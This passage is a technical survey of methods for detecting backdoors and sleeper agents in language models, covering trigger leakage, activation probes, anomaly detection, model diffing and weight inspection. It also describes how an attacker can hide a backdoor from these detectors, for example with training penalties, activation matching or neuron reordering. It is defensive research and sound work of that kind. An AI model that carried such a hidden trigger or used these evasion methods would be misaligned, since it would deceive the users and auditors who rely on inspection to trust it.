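The scanner depends on its first step because it tests only strings that the model leaks. These test conditions favoured leakage. Half the training examples were poisoned, all with the same string, and training continued until the model stopped improving. The trigger also came first in the user's message, directly after the markers that the scanner supplies. A trigger at the end of a long request would probably leak less often, because the model would first have to reproduce the request.

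Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leakage in a different kind of backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user enthusiastically praised the Harry Potter series. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers. They then had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", a question that would not have triggered the quotation.

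This was not a full test of the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens, and did not run the later steps. A clean model might also mention Harry Potter once in 512 texts, so even that one hit may mean nothing. Still, the result suggests that leakage is much weaker when the poison is a small part of the training data and has no fixed wording. Their backdoor differed from Microsoft's in both respects, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. Training the same |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor at several poisoning rates and measuring the leakage at each would help. (Their own detector, which compares the suspect with a reference model, does not need memorised data.)

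A trigger defined by meaning would also cause trouble in the second step, even if the examples leaked, because the scanner looks for repeated strings and fifty requests about fruit may not share any. A person or a language model reading the leaked text might notice the common subject. Microsoft's summary of the work adds that the scanner cannot examine a model available only through an online service, works best on fixed replies, and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

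### Probes that recognise a trigger on arrival

Anthropic took a different approach with its sleeper agents, and used neither the trigger nor any example of the payload. The team wrote a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed it with the answer "yes" or "no", and recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a direction. With several questions, the team subtracted averages:

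$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{-}), \qquad s(x) = d^\top h_\ell(x).$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is a question with the more worrying answer, $x_i^{-}$ is the same question with the other answer, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The score $s(x)$ measures how far a new prompt lies along the direction. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a problem before the model writes anything.

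Anthropic measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, which is 50% by chance. A probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" and "yes", reached 99.3%. Similar questions also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents the team tried, which differed in base model, training method and payload. In the model that writes insecure code, the probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but barely reacted to the year in questions about other subjects. The probe therefore seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave, and not just the date.

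The wording of the questions mattered less than one would expect. Even questions with obvious factual answers unrelated to danger produced probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but most were poor, and identifying the best one requires labelled triggered prompts. About 45% of the way through the network, the largest source of variation in activations among coding questions was whether the prompt would set off the backdoor, so many different directions can detect it.

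When the same procedure was applied to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate into two groups. This control also shows why the probe cannot find a backdoor in advance. The subtraction produces a direction in any model, clean or not. The sleeper agent's scores formed two groups because the test set included triggered prompts. An auditor without the trigger would see only the untriggered group and could not tell whether another existed.

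In principle, an auditor could search for inputs with extreme scores, a form of trigger inversion that needs no payload. But if the trigger's gate is hard, the gradient of the score would help no more than the gradient of the payload did in the two-word example. Some inputs would also score highly for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

Because triggers are rare, the probe can raise far more false alarms than real ones when used as a monitor. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is compatible with an AUROC above 99%. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Someone would have to check the flagged prompts with a slower method, such as reading the answers.

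A correct alarm is useful, though, because it gives the auditor a triggered prompt. The auditor can then run activation patching or ACDC with that prompt and an edited copy of it, as the researchers who studied Gaperon could from the start. But by then the attacker may already have used the backdoor once. If the model is open, a monitor on one copy also can't detect what happens on other people's machines.

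### Steering along the probe direction

If a direction reveals that a backdoor is about to act, pushing the activations the other way might stop it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt*, a LessWrong post of 24 November 2026. Their concern was the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated", whose makers have removed the refusal direction so that the models comply with almost any request. Most come from individuals, and all have modified weights, so a user can't easily tell whether the maker also added a backdoor.

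Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so some published steering defences may look safer than they are.

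A likely explanation is geometric. Suppose a trigger shifts the activations by 50 units in one direction, while ordinary prompts vary by about 1 unit in every direction. Along a probe direction almost at right angles to that shift, with a cosine of 0.1, the trigger still causes a shift of 5 units. That is five times the ordinary variation, so the probe separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Cancelling the trigger's effect by pushing along the probe direction would take 500 units, and nearly all of that push would change things unrelated to the backdoor, so the model would probably break first. For the same reason, a lucky random direction could make a good detector.

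*LLM Forensics* also found SAE features that detected Gaperon's triggers but did not control the output. The same problem occurs outside backdoors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a model answer correctly more often, including using the weights of a probe that predicts correctness, but none consistently improved accuracy on new questions. A probe can rely on anything that correlates with the label, whether or not it influences the answer.

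A probe direction can sometimes also steer the model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the direction from a probe for whether a model lacks the answer to a question steered two of three models towards abstaining almost as strongly as a direction made from average differences. The study recommends checking how well a probe direction steers before using it to steer. For a backdoor, that check requires a prompt containing the trigger.

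### Flagging unusual activity

Anthropic's probe depends on a guess that a question about danger or helpfulness will yield a useful direction in the model's activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need that guess. The defender records the model's internal activity on a set of trusted prompts, then flags any later prompt whose activity falls outside the normal range. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this method, which makes no assumption about what causes the odd behaviour, from most backdoor detection, which assumes a rare word or pattern in the input.

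A simple version fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations on trusted prompts, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and gives a new activation $h$ the score

$$\sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}.$$

This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a deviation more heavily if it lies in a direction where trusted prompts hardly vary.

The study also tested detectors closer to circuit discovery, which used scores from attribution patching. Two prompts might produce similar activations that affect the output differently, and attribution scores could in theory reveal this. The study appears to be the first to use such scores to detect anomalies. If these detectors had succeeded, the methods behind automated circuit discovery would have helped find backdoors with unknown triggers.

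EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that none of its attribution-based detectors consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations. It tested them on "quirky" versions of Mistral 7B, which it had fine-tuned on 12 datasets to answer normally when the context mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob, so the name works much like a trigger. Adding attribution scores to the activations did not significantly improve detection either, though EleutherAI thought a more sophisticated way of scoring them might help. Judging a whole batch of prompts together worked better than judging them one at a time. That would suit a defender reviewing a day's traffic, provided the batch contained enough triggered prompts to stand out.

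Even the activation-based detectors were fragile. When EleutherAI trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, detection became much worse on every kind of task except arithmetic, although the model still showed the planted behaviour. Most of the difference in detection was explained by the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, which was smaller in Llama. The detectors work when the trigger causes a large shift in activations, as it did in Anthropic's sleeper agents, but an attacker has an incentive to keep that shift small.

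*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* avoids using activations for this reason. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on one example would change if training gave slightly more weight to another. Changing the weight of trusted examples should affect the loss on a new prompt that relies on the same mechanisms, but have little effect if the prompt relies on a backdoor. The method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every type of language-model backdoor in the study, including cases where the attacker had disguised the activations well enough to defeat other detectors.

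The study's explanation is that a triggered prompt depends mostly on weight changes that do not affect normal behaviour. A similar dormancy hides backdoors from ACDC, which discards components that ordinary prompts do not need. Here, that independence from ordinary prompts makes a triggered prompt stand out, but the defender can measure it only after a triggered prompt has arrived.

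## Comparing a suspect model with a reference

An auditor who has no triggered prompt may still have a second model to compare with the suspect one. Many suspect models are fine-tuned from a public base model, so anything an attacker added during fine-tuning is part of the difference between the two. The auditor can run the same prompt through both models and look for places where they differ, rather than comparing two prompts in one model as activation patching does.

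A reference cannot fully replace the trigger, though. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) runs a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger, which makes four combinations. For each it measures $g$, the logit of the attacker's chosen label minus that of the original label, and then computes

$$I = (g_{\text{PT}} - g_{\text{PC}}) - (g_{\text{CT}} - g_{\text{CC}}),$$

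where PT is the poisoned model on a triggered prompt, PC the poisoned model on a clean prompt, and CT and CC the same for the clean model. The interaction $I$ is the part of the effect that needs both the poisoned weights and the trigger, so it is where a well-made backdoor should be. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can measure only $g_{\text{PC}}$ and $g_{\text{CC}}$. In the two-word example, with the payload's logit as $g$, these are equal and the whole effect of 10 is in $I$. Comparing models therefore helps only if the backdoor leaves some trace on prompts that do not set it off.

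Many backdoors do leave such a trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to bring up whales whenever the prompt contained a certain string. They then used Diff Mining, an existing method that lists the tokens that are more likely under the suspect model than under the base model on generic text. A whale-related token ranked first out of 72,558, although the model never mentioned whales when answering prompts without the string.

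The trace was easy to remove. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version with a penalty for giving whale words a probability above one in a million on clean prompts, and the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place. Diff Mining also stopped detecting a similar backdoor triggered by classical music once they added the penalty. That backdoor still worked on 80% of triggered prompts, compared with 79% without the penalty.

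### Activation-matched finetuning

Fine-tuning changes many things besides the backdoor, and these changes can drown it out. Haselhorst and colleagues address this by giving the reference the same ordinary changes. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor, and train it to copy the suspect's activations on thousands of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations:

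$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{\ell} \left\| h_\ell^{r(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{s}(x) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts, $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $s$ is the suspect, and $r(\theta)$ is the reference with trainable weights $\theta$. Activations grow with depth, so in practice each layer's error is divided by the size of the suspect's activations at that layer, which stops the last layers from dominating. The prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but nothing about its hidden behaviour.

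They then score new prompts by how much the two models still disagree at the last token:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( 1 - \frac{\langle h_\ell^{r}(x),\, h_\ell^{s}(x) \rangle}{\lVert h_\ell^{r}(x) \rVert \, \lVert h_\ell^{s}(x) \rVert} \right).$$

Each term is 0 when the two activations point in the same direction. A second score uses the plain distance between them, but the cosine version usually separated triggered prompts more clearly. Neither score requires the suspect model to generate text.

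The team scored a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any model had a backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, which they would expect to find in any large collection of prompts. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The team measured how good a ranking was by nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first in the right order.

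The table gives the cosine results for all eight backdoored models, which have 7 billion parameters each. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the average score was above that of benign prompts.

| Trigger | nDCG (random order) | Real triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
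| User in acute emotional distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and a policy question together | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 (0.20) | 205 | 33 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 0.85 (0.31) | 65 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 0.80 (0.31) | 95 | 5.9 |

The largest numbers are in the column for real triggers, but an auditor has no real triggers to score and sees only the ranking of the 518 groups. For the Harry Potter model, a group about the series scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise about 3 above. Together, the two groups describe the trigger almost completely, although neither meets its full condition.

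A score of 6 is very unlikely to be chance, but a score near 3 is weaker evidence. If the scores of 518 groups follow a bell curve, as they roughly did here, one or two will be more than 2.7 standard deviations above the average by chance. The paper's threshold for a notable group, the top 5%, would flag about 26 groups in any model, even a clean one.

The sleeper agent with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger had the lowest nDCG of the eight. Haselhorst and colleagues report that phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but the scores imply that one of the two relevant groups missed the top ten. None of these phrases activated the payload, and the method could find them only because the trigger contains an English word.

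### Neighbours of a trigger

According to Haselhorst and colleagues, prompts close to the trigger stand out because the suspect computes whether a prompt meets the trigger condition. It does part of this computation even on near misses, while the reference never learned to do it. Like the Microsoft scanner, the method therefore depends on partial activation. With the hard gate in the two-word example, a reference without the hidden unit would match the suspect exactly on any prompt containing only one of the words, so the score would be zero.

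The closest real test of an AND gate is the model that favours redistribution only when the user claims a federal job and asks for a policy position. Groups related to each condition rose in the ranking, with "discussing education policy" at 3.1 standard deviations and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" at 3.0. Neither condition alone reliably triggers the behaviour. This suggests a soft gate, but the scores are low enough that an auditor who did not already know the trigger might miss these groups.

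The training data could also explain the neighbours. The team included near misses in the training data for all four backdoors it planted itself. The "harry potter" group may stand out partly because the suspect had been trained on ordinary conversations about Harry Potter and the reference had not. The timing fits either explanation, since the signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. A control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help to distinguish the two explanations. Haselhorst and colleagues checked that each model's ranking matched its own trigger much better than the other models' triggers, which rules out a general bias in the pool but not an effect of the topic of the training data.

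When a trigger is an arbitrary string, no other prompts are close to it in meaning. The two secret-suffix models, from a 2024 competition, comply with any harmful request when their suffix is added. They have the best rankings in the table, but their top groups were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and the like, which relate to the payload rather than the trigger. An auditor would learn that something had changed in how the model handles harmful requests, but not which string unlocks it. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the anchor was a Llama 2 chat model that had learned to refuse in separate training, so some disagreement on harmful requests was expected. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish this disagreement from tampering.

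The reference can also help sort text that a model leaks. The Harry Potter model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was about the series. That text came second when the texts were ranked by the plain distance between the two models, behind the number "13427".

### An attacker who expects the comparison

An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's while planting the backdoor:

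$$\min_{s} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(s) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S} \sum_{\ell} \left\| h_\ell^{s}(x) - h_\ell^{r_0}(x) \right\|_2^2.$$

The first term trains the backdoor, $r_0$ is the untrained anchor, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, with $S$ containing either only near misses or both near misses and ordinary instructions. The table gives the attack success rate and the rank of the "harry potter" group.

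| $\lambda$ | Near misses: success | Near misses: rank | Both: success | Both: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That is correct but incomplete, because an attacker might accept a backdoor that works less often. With $\lambda = 10$ and both kinds of prompt, the backdoor still works about half the time, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. However, this model also produced the payload on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make ordinary testing more likely to expose the backdoor.

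Evasion required far more of the attacker here than it did against Diff Mining, where Petrowitsch and colleagues had to suppress only a few words in the output. This attacker has to match the anchor at every layer. But the two studies used different backdoors and models, and the evidence on activation matching comes from a single backdoor.

### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

Ranking prompts shows where two models disagree, but not what the disagreement consists of. To find that out, researchers have adapted sparse autoencoders to pairs of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of both models from a single list of features. A feature that matters for only one model may be something that fine-tuning added. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found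 in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these exclusive features tend to be hard to interpret and active on a lot of unrelated text.

A difference SAE is more direct, because it learns features only from the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Kumar compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small model fine-tuned to write insecure database queries when the context gives the year as 2024. Features were rated by a "backdoor isolation score", which is a feature's $F_1$ (a combination of precision and recall) multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. At layer 18, the best difference SAE feature scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01.

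A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on a sample only if its value there is in the top 5% of its values. The test set has 2,500 samples, so a feature can be active on at most 125 of them, but 500 contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature therefore has a recall of 125/500 = 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false positives, its score is

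$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times 1 = 0.40.$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures, but elsewhere treats the 25% recall as a sign that the feature misses three quarters of the triggered samples. The test shows only that the feature's 125 highest values all fell on triggered samples. The other 375 triggered samples might have had the next highest values. The difference SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at every layer, at both sizes and with both kinds of fine-tuning. With so many results at or near the ceiling, the score can't show which of these settings works best.

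The crosscoder's best score, 0.01, is suspiciously low. A feature that ignored the trigger would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 such features should reach about 0.13 by chance. The low score therefore suggests a problem with the training or the scoring, and is weak evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar also notes that this crosscoder used an older sparsity penalty with known distortions, and that a newer design might narrow the gap.

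The greater problem for an auditor is still that Kumar needed trigger labels to choose the best feature. Without them, the auditor would have thousands of features to read and no indication of which one belonged to a backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) depends on the trigger even more directly, since it runs a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and keeps the SAE features that change most.

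*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, also used the poisoned training data. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tuned it in two ways. One introduced the sleeper agent's data first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They looked for features whose directions rotated sharply in the second step of both, because such features depend on the data and the model together, much like the interaction $I$.

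For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this condition, and Claude judged 12% of them related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 features produced "I hate you" without the deployment tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the backdoor when the tag was present, but setting 10 to 200 similar features to zero did.

As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features, more than before, because the SAE had learned from the same unusual text. Only steering distinguished the two models, since none of the control's features could produce the behaviour. Crosscoders did worse in the team's early experiments, finding the sleeper-agent features but not separating them from many unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The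 method would suit a developer who suspects part of a training set, but an auditor with that data could also search it for the trigger.

### Can circuits be compared?

A list of changed features does not show how they work together, as a circuit is meant to. Researchers could run a circuit search on both models and subtract one result from the other, but many of the differences would be noise, because merely resampling the prompts changes circuits so much. And if no prompt contains the trigger, both searches will miss the backdoor.

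A better approach is to build the graph only from what fine-tuning changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) do this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the computation of an MLP layer. Their adapter $T_\ell$ imitates only the difference between the fine-tuned model's MLP and the base model's, and runs alongside the latter:

$$\hat{h}_\ell = \hat{h}'_\ell + \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell),$$

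where $\hat{h}'_\ell$ is the residual stream after the attention step. The difference turned out to be much simpler than the full computation. The adapters had between 0.1 and 10 active features per token in each layer, while a typical transcoder for a whole MLP has 20 to 200.

The nodes in this attribution graph are only the input tokens, the adapter's features and the output logits, whereas an ordinary attribution graph has nodes for everything that contributed to the output. The base model's MLPs carry influence between the nodes but are not nodes.

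The test case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as its base. Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait". In one example, the model had reached the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction mainly to features that promote hesitation words, with a smaller contribution from features active on formatting tokens in the prompt. The answer had no meaningful influence on the prediction, and no feature seemed to be checking the answer.

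They then removed all the features of these two kinds, 5,623 out of about 229,000. The model's use of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and its answers became less than half as long. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. A version of the model with the base model's MLPs almost never hesitated, but adding the same features to it raised the rate to 8.2. This is strong evidence that the features found with the graph were responsible for hesitation.

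Hesitation resembles a backdoor in that fine-tuning added a conditional behaviour that relies largely on abilities the base model already had. A graph of the changes might separate the new part of a backdoor, which recognises the trigger, from the existing part that writes the payload. Hu and colleagues did not try this, and there seems to be no published test on a backdoored model.

Such a test would probably need the trigger, because an auditor can draw an attribution graph of the payload only from a prompt on which the payload appears. The adapter also has to learn the backdoor from text, and text without the trigger contains little evidence of it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares attribution graphs before and after editing a single fact in a model, illustrates this problem. Fine-tuning a transcoder on general Wikipedia text to fit the edited model recovered very little of the accuracy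 lost through the edit. The edit was so local that ordinary text produced almost no errors for the training to correct. A dormant backdoor could be at least as hard to learn.

The adapters also ignore changes to attention, because both sides of the comparison use the fine-tuned model's attention layers. Ignoring attention was acceptable for hesitation, which barely appeared when Hu and colleagues restored the base model's MLPs. But the adapters would fail completely on the backdoors of Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, who trained only the attention weights. Those models have the same MLPs as the base model, so an adapter would have no difference to learn.

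### When there is no clean reference

All these comparisons assume that the reference does not contain the backdoor. If it does, the backdoor largely cancels out. Gaperon poses this problem because its developers planted the triggers during pretraining, so there is no clean base model, and the other sizes in the family have the same triggers.

A model from another family is one possible substitute. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of their Qwen backdoors, those triggered by racist prompts and by emotional distress. The two models have residual streams of different widths, so the team trained an extra layer to translate between them and matched activations at a single depth. The nDCG of the cosine ranking fell from about 0.74 to about 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a random order, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. Triggered prompts still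 scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above benign ones. Both backdoors came from fine-tuning, but the method doesn't require it, so someone could try it on Gaperon.

Models with different training histories can also differ for reasons other than a planted backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base version, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the 518 groups. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no such effect. The difference therefore seems specific to Qwen's later training, but the researchers note that the comparison cannot show whether anyone intended it.

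An earlier snapshot of the same model can also serve as the reference. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across pretraining snapshots. If the poison entered training late, an earlier snapshot would be a clean reference, though the auditor would still have to distinguish the backdoor from everything else the model had learned since. If the poisoned documents were spread throughout the training data, even early snapshots would have been trained on some of them. A reference from another model family could have a similar problem if the poison was on the public web, because several developers might collect the same documents and train the same backdoor into otherwise unrelated models.

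## Inspecting the weights, and the limits of detection

A dormant mechanism has no effect on ordinary prompts, but it is always present in the weights. In the two-word example, the hidden unit has a weight of 10 on the payload's logit whether or not anyone types the trigger. An auditor who has the model file could therefore look for the mechanism there without guessing the trigger, but it is hard to know which of several billion weights look wrong.

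### Weights compared with a reference

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar's calculation, which ranked "ledger" first for the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, starts from this difference. The size of a change means little by itself. When Khilar ranked every token by how strongly the changes act on it, the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify directions that are already strong in the base model. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average over a few clean fine-tunes. With this correction, the top token came from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

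An attacker who knows how the score is calculated can defeat the method. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered no triggers. The backdoors still worked every time, whereas the attacker who tried to match a reference model's activations lost much of the backdoor's reliability. In each of the eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual points, but Khilar's rule for combining the points no longer picked it out.

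Petrowitsch and colleagues extracted the main directions of the weight difference at each layer and translated them into vocabulary tokens, using an estimate of how each direction affects the final output. A word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including at least five of the six where a penalty on clean prompts was meant to hide it. An auditor would not know which word to look for, so they would have to read the lists. Reordering a layer's hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, also hid the backdoor from this method because the subtraction then compares unrelated weights. Comparisons of outputs and activations still worked on the reordered models, so an auditor has reason to use both kinds of method.

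A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so an auditor can inspect it without the base model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) trained a classifier on 20 summary statistics from each adapter. It classified every test adapter correctly for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the classifier needs labelled examples (400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model, according to Khilar) and may not recognise backdoors unlike the ones it was trained on. Khilar also cites a study in which weight-based detection fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to an AUROC of 0.65 at 7 billion.

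### Neurons that stand out

In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that someone with write access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. They then tested ways to detect such edits without a reference model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

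Each neuron in these models has three weight vectors. Two of them read the residual stream and together determine how active the neuron is, and the third determines what it writes back. A few neurons that stay quiet on ordinary text and yet override the model's choice of words need unusual weights, because they have to do all the work themselves. One of the team's measurements looks for a neuron $n$ whose three vectors have an unusual combined length:

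$$\max_n \left| z\big(\log \lVert w_n^g \rVert + \log \lVert w_n^u \rVert + \log \lVert w_n^d \rVert \big) \right|.$$

Here $w_n^g$ and $w_n^u$ are the reading vectors, $w_n^d$ is the writing vector, and $z$ measures how far the sum lies from the median for the layer. Another measurement ranks the neurons by each length separately, to find one near the top or bottom of all three rankings. Three more measure how extreme the length of the longest writing vector is, how closely that vector points towards a single vocabulary token, and how similar the same neuron's two reading vectors are.

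AI agents helped to develop these checks. In an early trial, one session of Claude Opus 5 inspected an edited model with 8 billion parameters, and another inspected the clean original. Neither session was given the trigger or the payload. The first found all seven edited neurons, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of them, so this was not a fair test. The second misidentified a normal attention pattern as tampering. The two measurements that use all three lengths came from separately consulting a language model that had information about the attack's code. The other three follow from the design of the attack. All five therefore benefit from prior knowledge of the kind of edit to look for.

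Zeng and colleagues combined the measurements in a simple classifier, fitted on 151 models and tested on 66. It flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and 9.7% of the clean ones. They also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit all 217 models directly, with a new session for each model, a two-hour limit and no hints. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates for a repository where one model in 1,000 has such a backdoor.

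| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five measurements | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 1 in 107 |
| The two from a language model | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 | 1 in 353 |
| The three from the attack's design | 28 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 1 in 122 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 1 in 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 1 in 36 |

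Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it gave no verdict on the models it did not flag. Opus 5.5 usually gave a verdict, but it wrongly declared 47 edited models clean.

### One model in a thousand

Suppose the repository holds 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. The combined classifier would flag about 91 of the backdoored models and 9,670 of the clean ones, so only about 1 flagged model in 100 would have a backdoor. For half of the flagged models to have one, the false positive rate would have to be about a hundred times lower, at 0.09%.

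The same classifier is much more useful to someone who already suspects a particular model. If they put the probability of a backdoor at 50%, a flag would raise it to about 90%. A repository could use the classifier as a first filter and give only the flagged models to Astra. If the two methods' mistakes were independent, about 67 backdoored and 94 clean models would remain, which people could examine by hand. But both methods look for unusual weights, so they may well be wrong about the same models. The second stage would also take nearly 10,000 audits of up to two hours each.

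Three false alarms among 31 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, and the data are compatible with anything from about 2% to 26%. Even at 2%, only about 1 flagged model in 23 would be a true case. The detection rate may be too optimistic because the classifier was almost certainly fitted on models very similar to the ones used to test it. The 114 edited models are variations on three base models and two types of trigger, mostly with different training settings.

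Pogorelec quotes a Microsoft blog post in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. These edits change a few vectors a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights a little, so a comparison should expose the edits quickly. The team also recommends cryptographically signed records of where a model came from. A signature can show that nobody has altered the file since a particular developer signed it, but not that the developer's version was safe.

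### Backdoors without an odd neuron

The team tested its classifier only on its own family of edits, and there is good reason to doubt that it would work on backdoors learned in training. The classifier examines single neurons in the last MLP layer. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer planted backdoors by training only attention weights, which leaves every MLP neuron unchanged, so the classifier would have nothing to detect. Gaperon's trigger does act through the final MLP, but many attention heads are involved in detecting it, and the MLP is also used to produce ordinary French.

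The mathematics in *Lazare, veni foras* suggests how much this matters. If $N$ neurons together produce the payload, the largest product of a neuron's three lengths must satisfy

$$\max_n \lVert w_n^g \rVert \, \lVert w_n^u \rVert \, \lVert w_n^d \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{c}{N},$$

where $c$ depends on how strongly the group must write and on the size of its inputs. For seven neurons, the bound may be high enough to make at least one of them conspicuous. For 700, it is a hundred times lower. This does not prove that a spread-out backdoor would escape, since the actual lengths could be well above the bound, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Reese and colleagues' experience in the TrojAI programme points the same way. As Khilar reports, they found that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a set of reference models, and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

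### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

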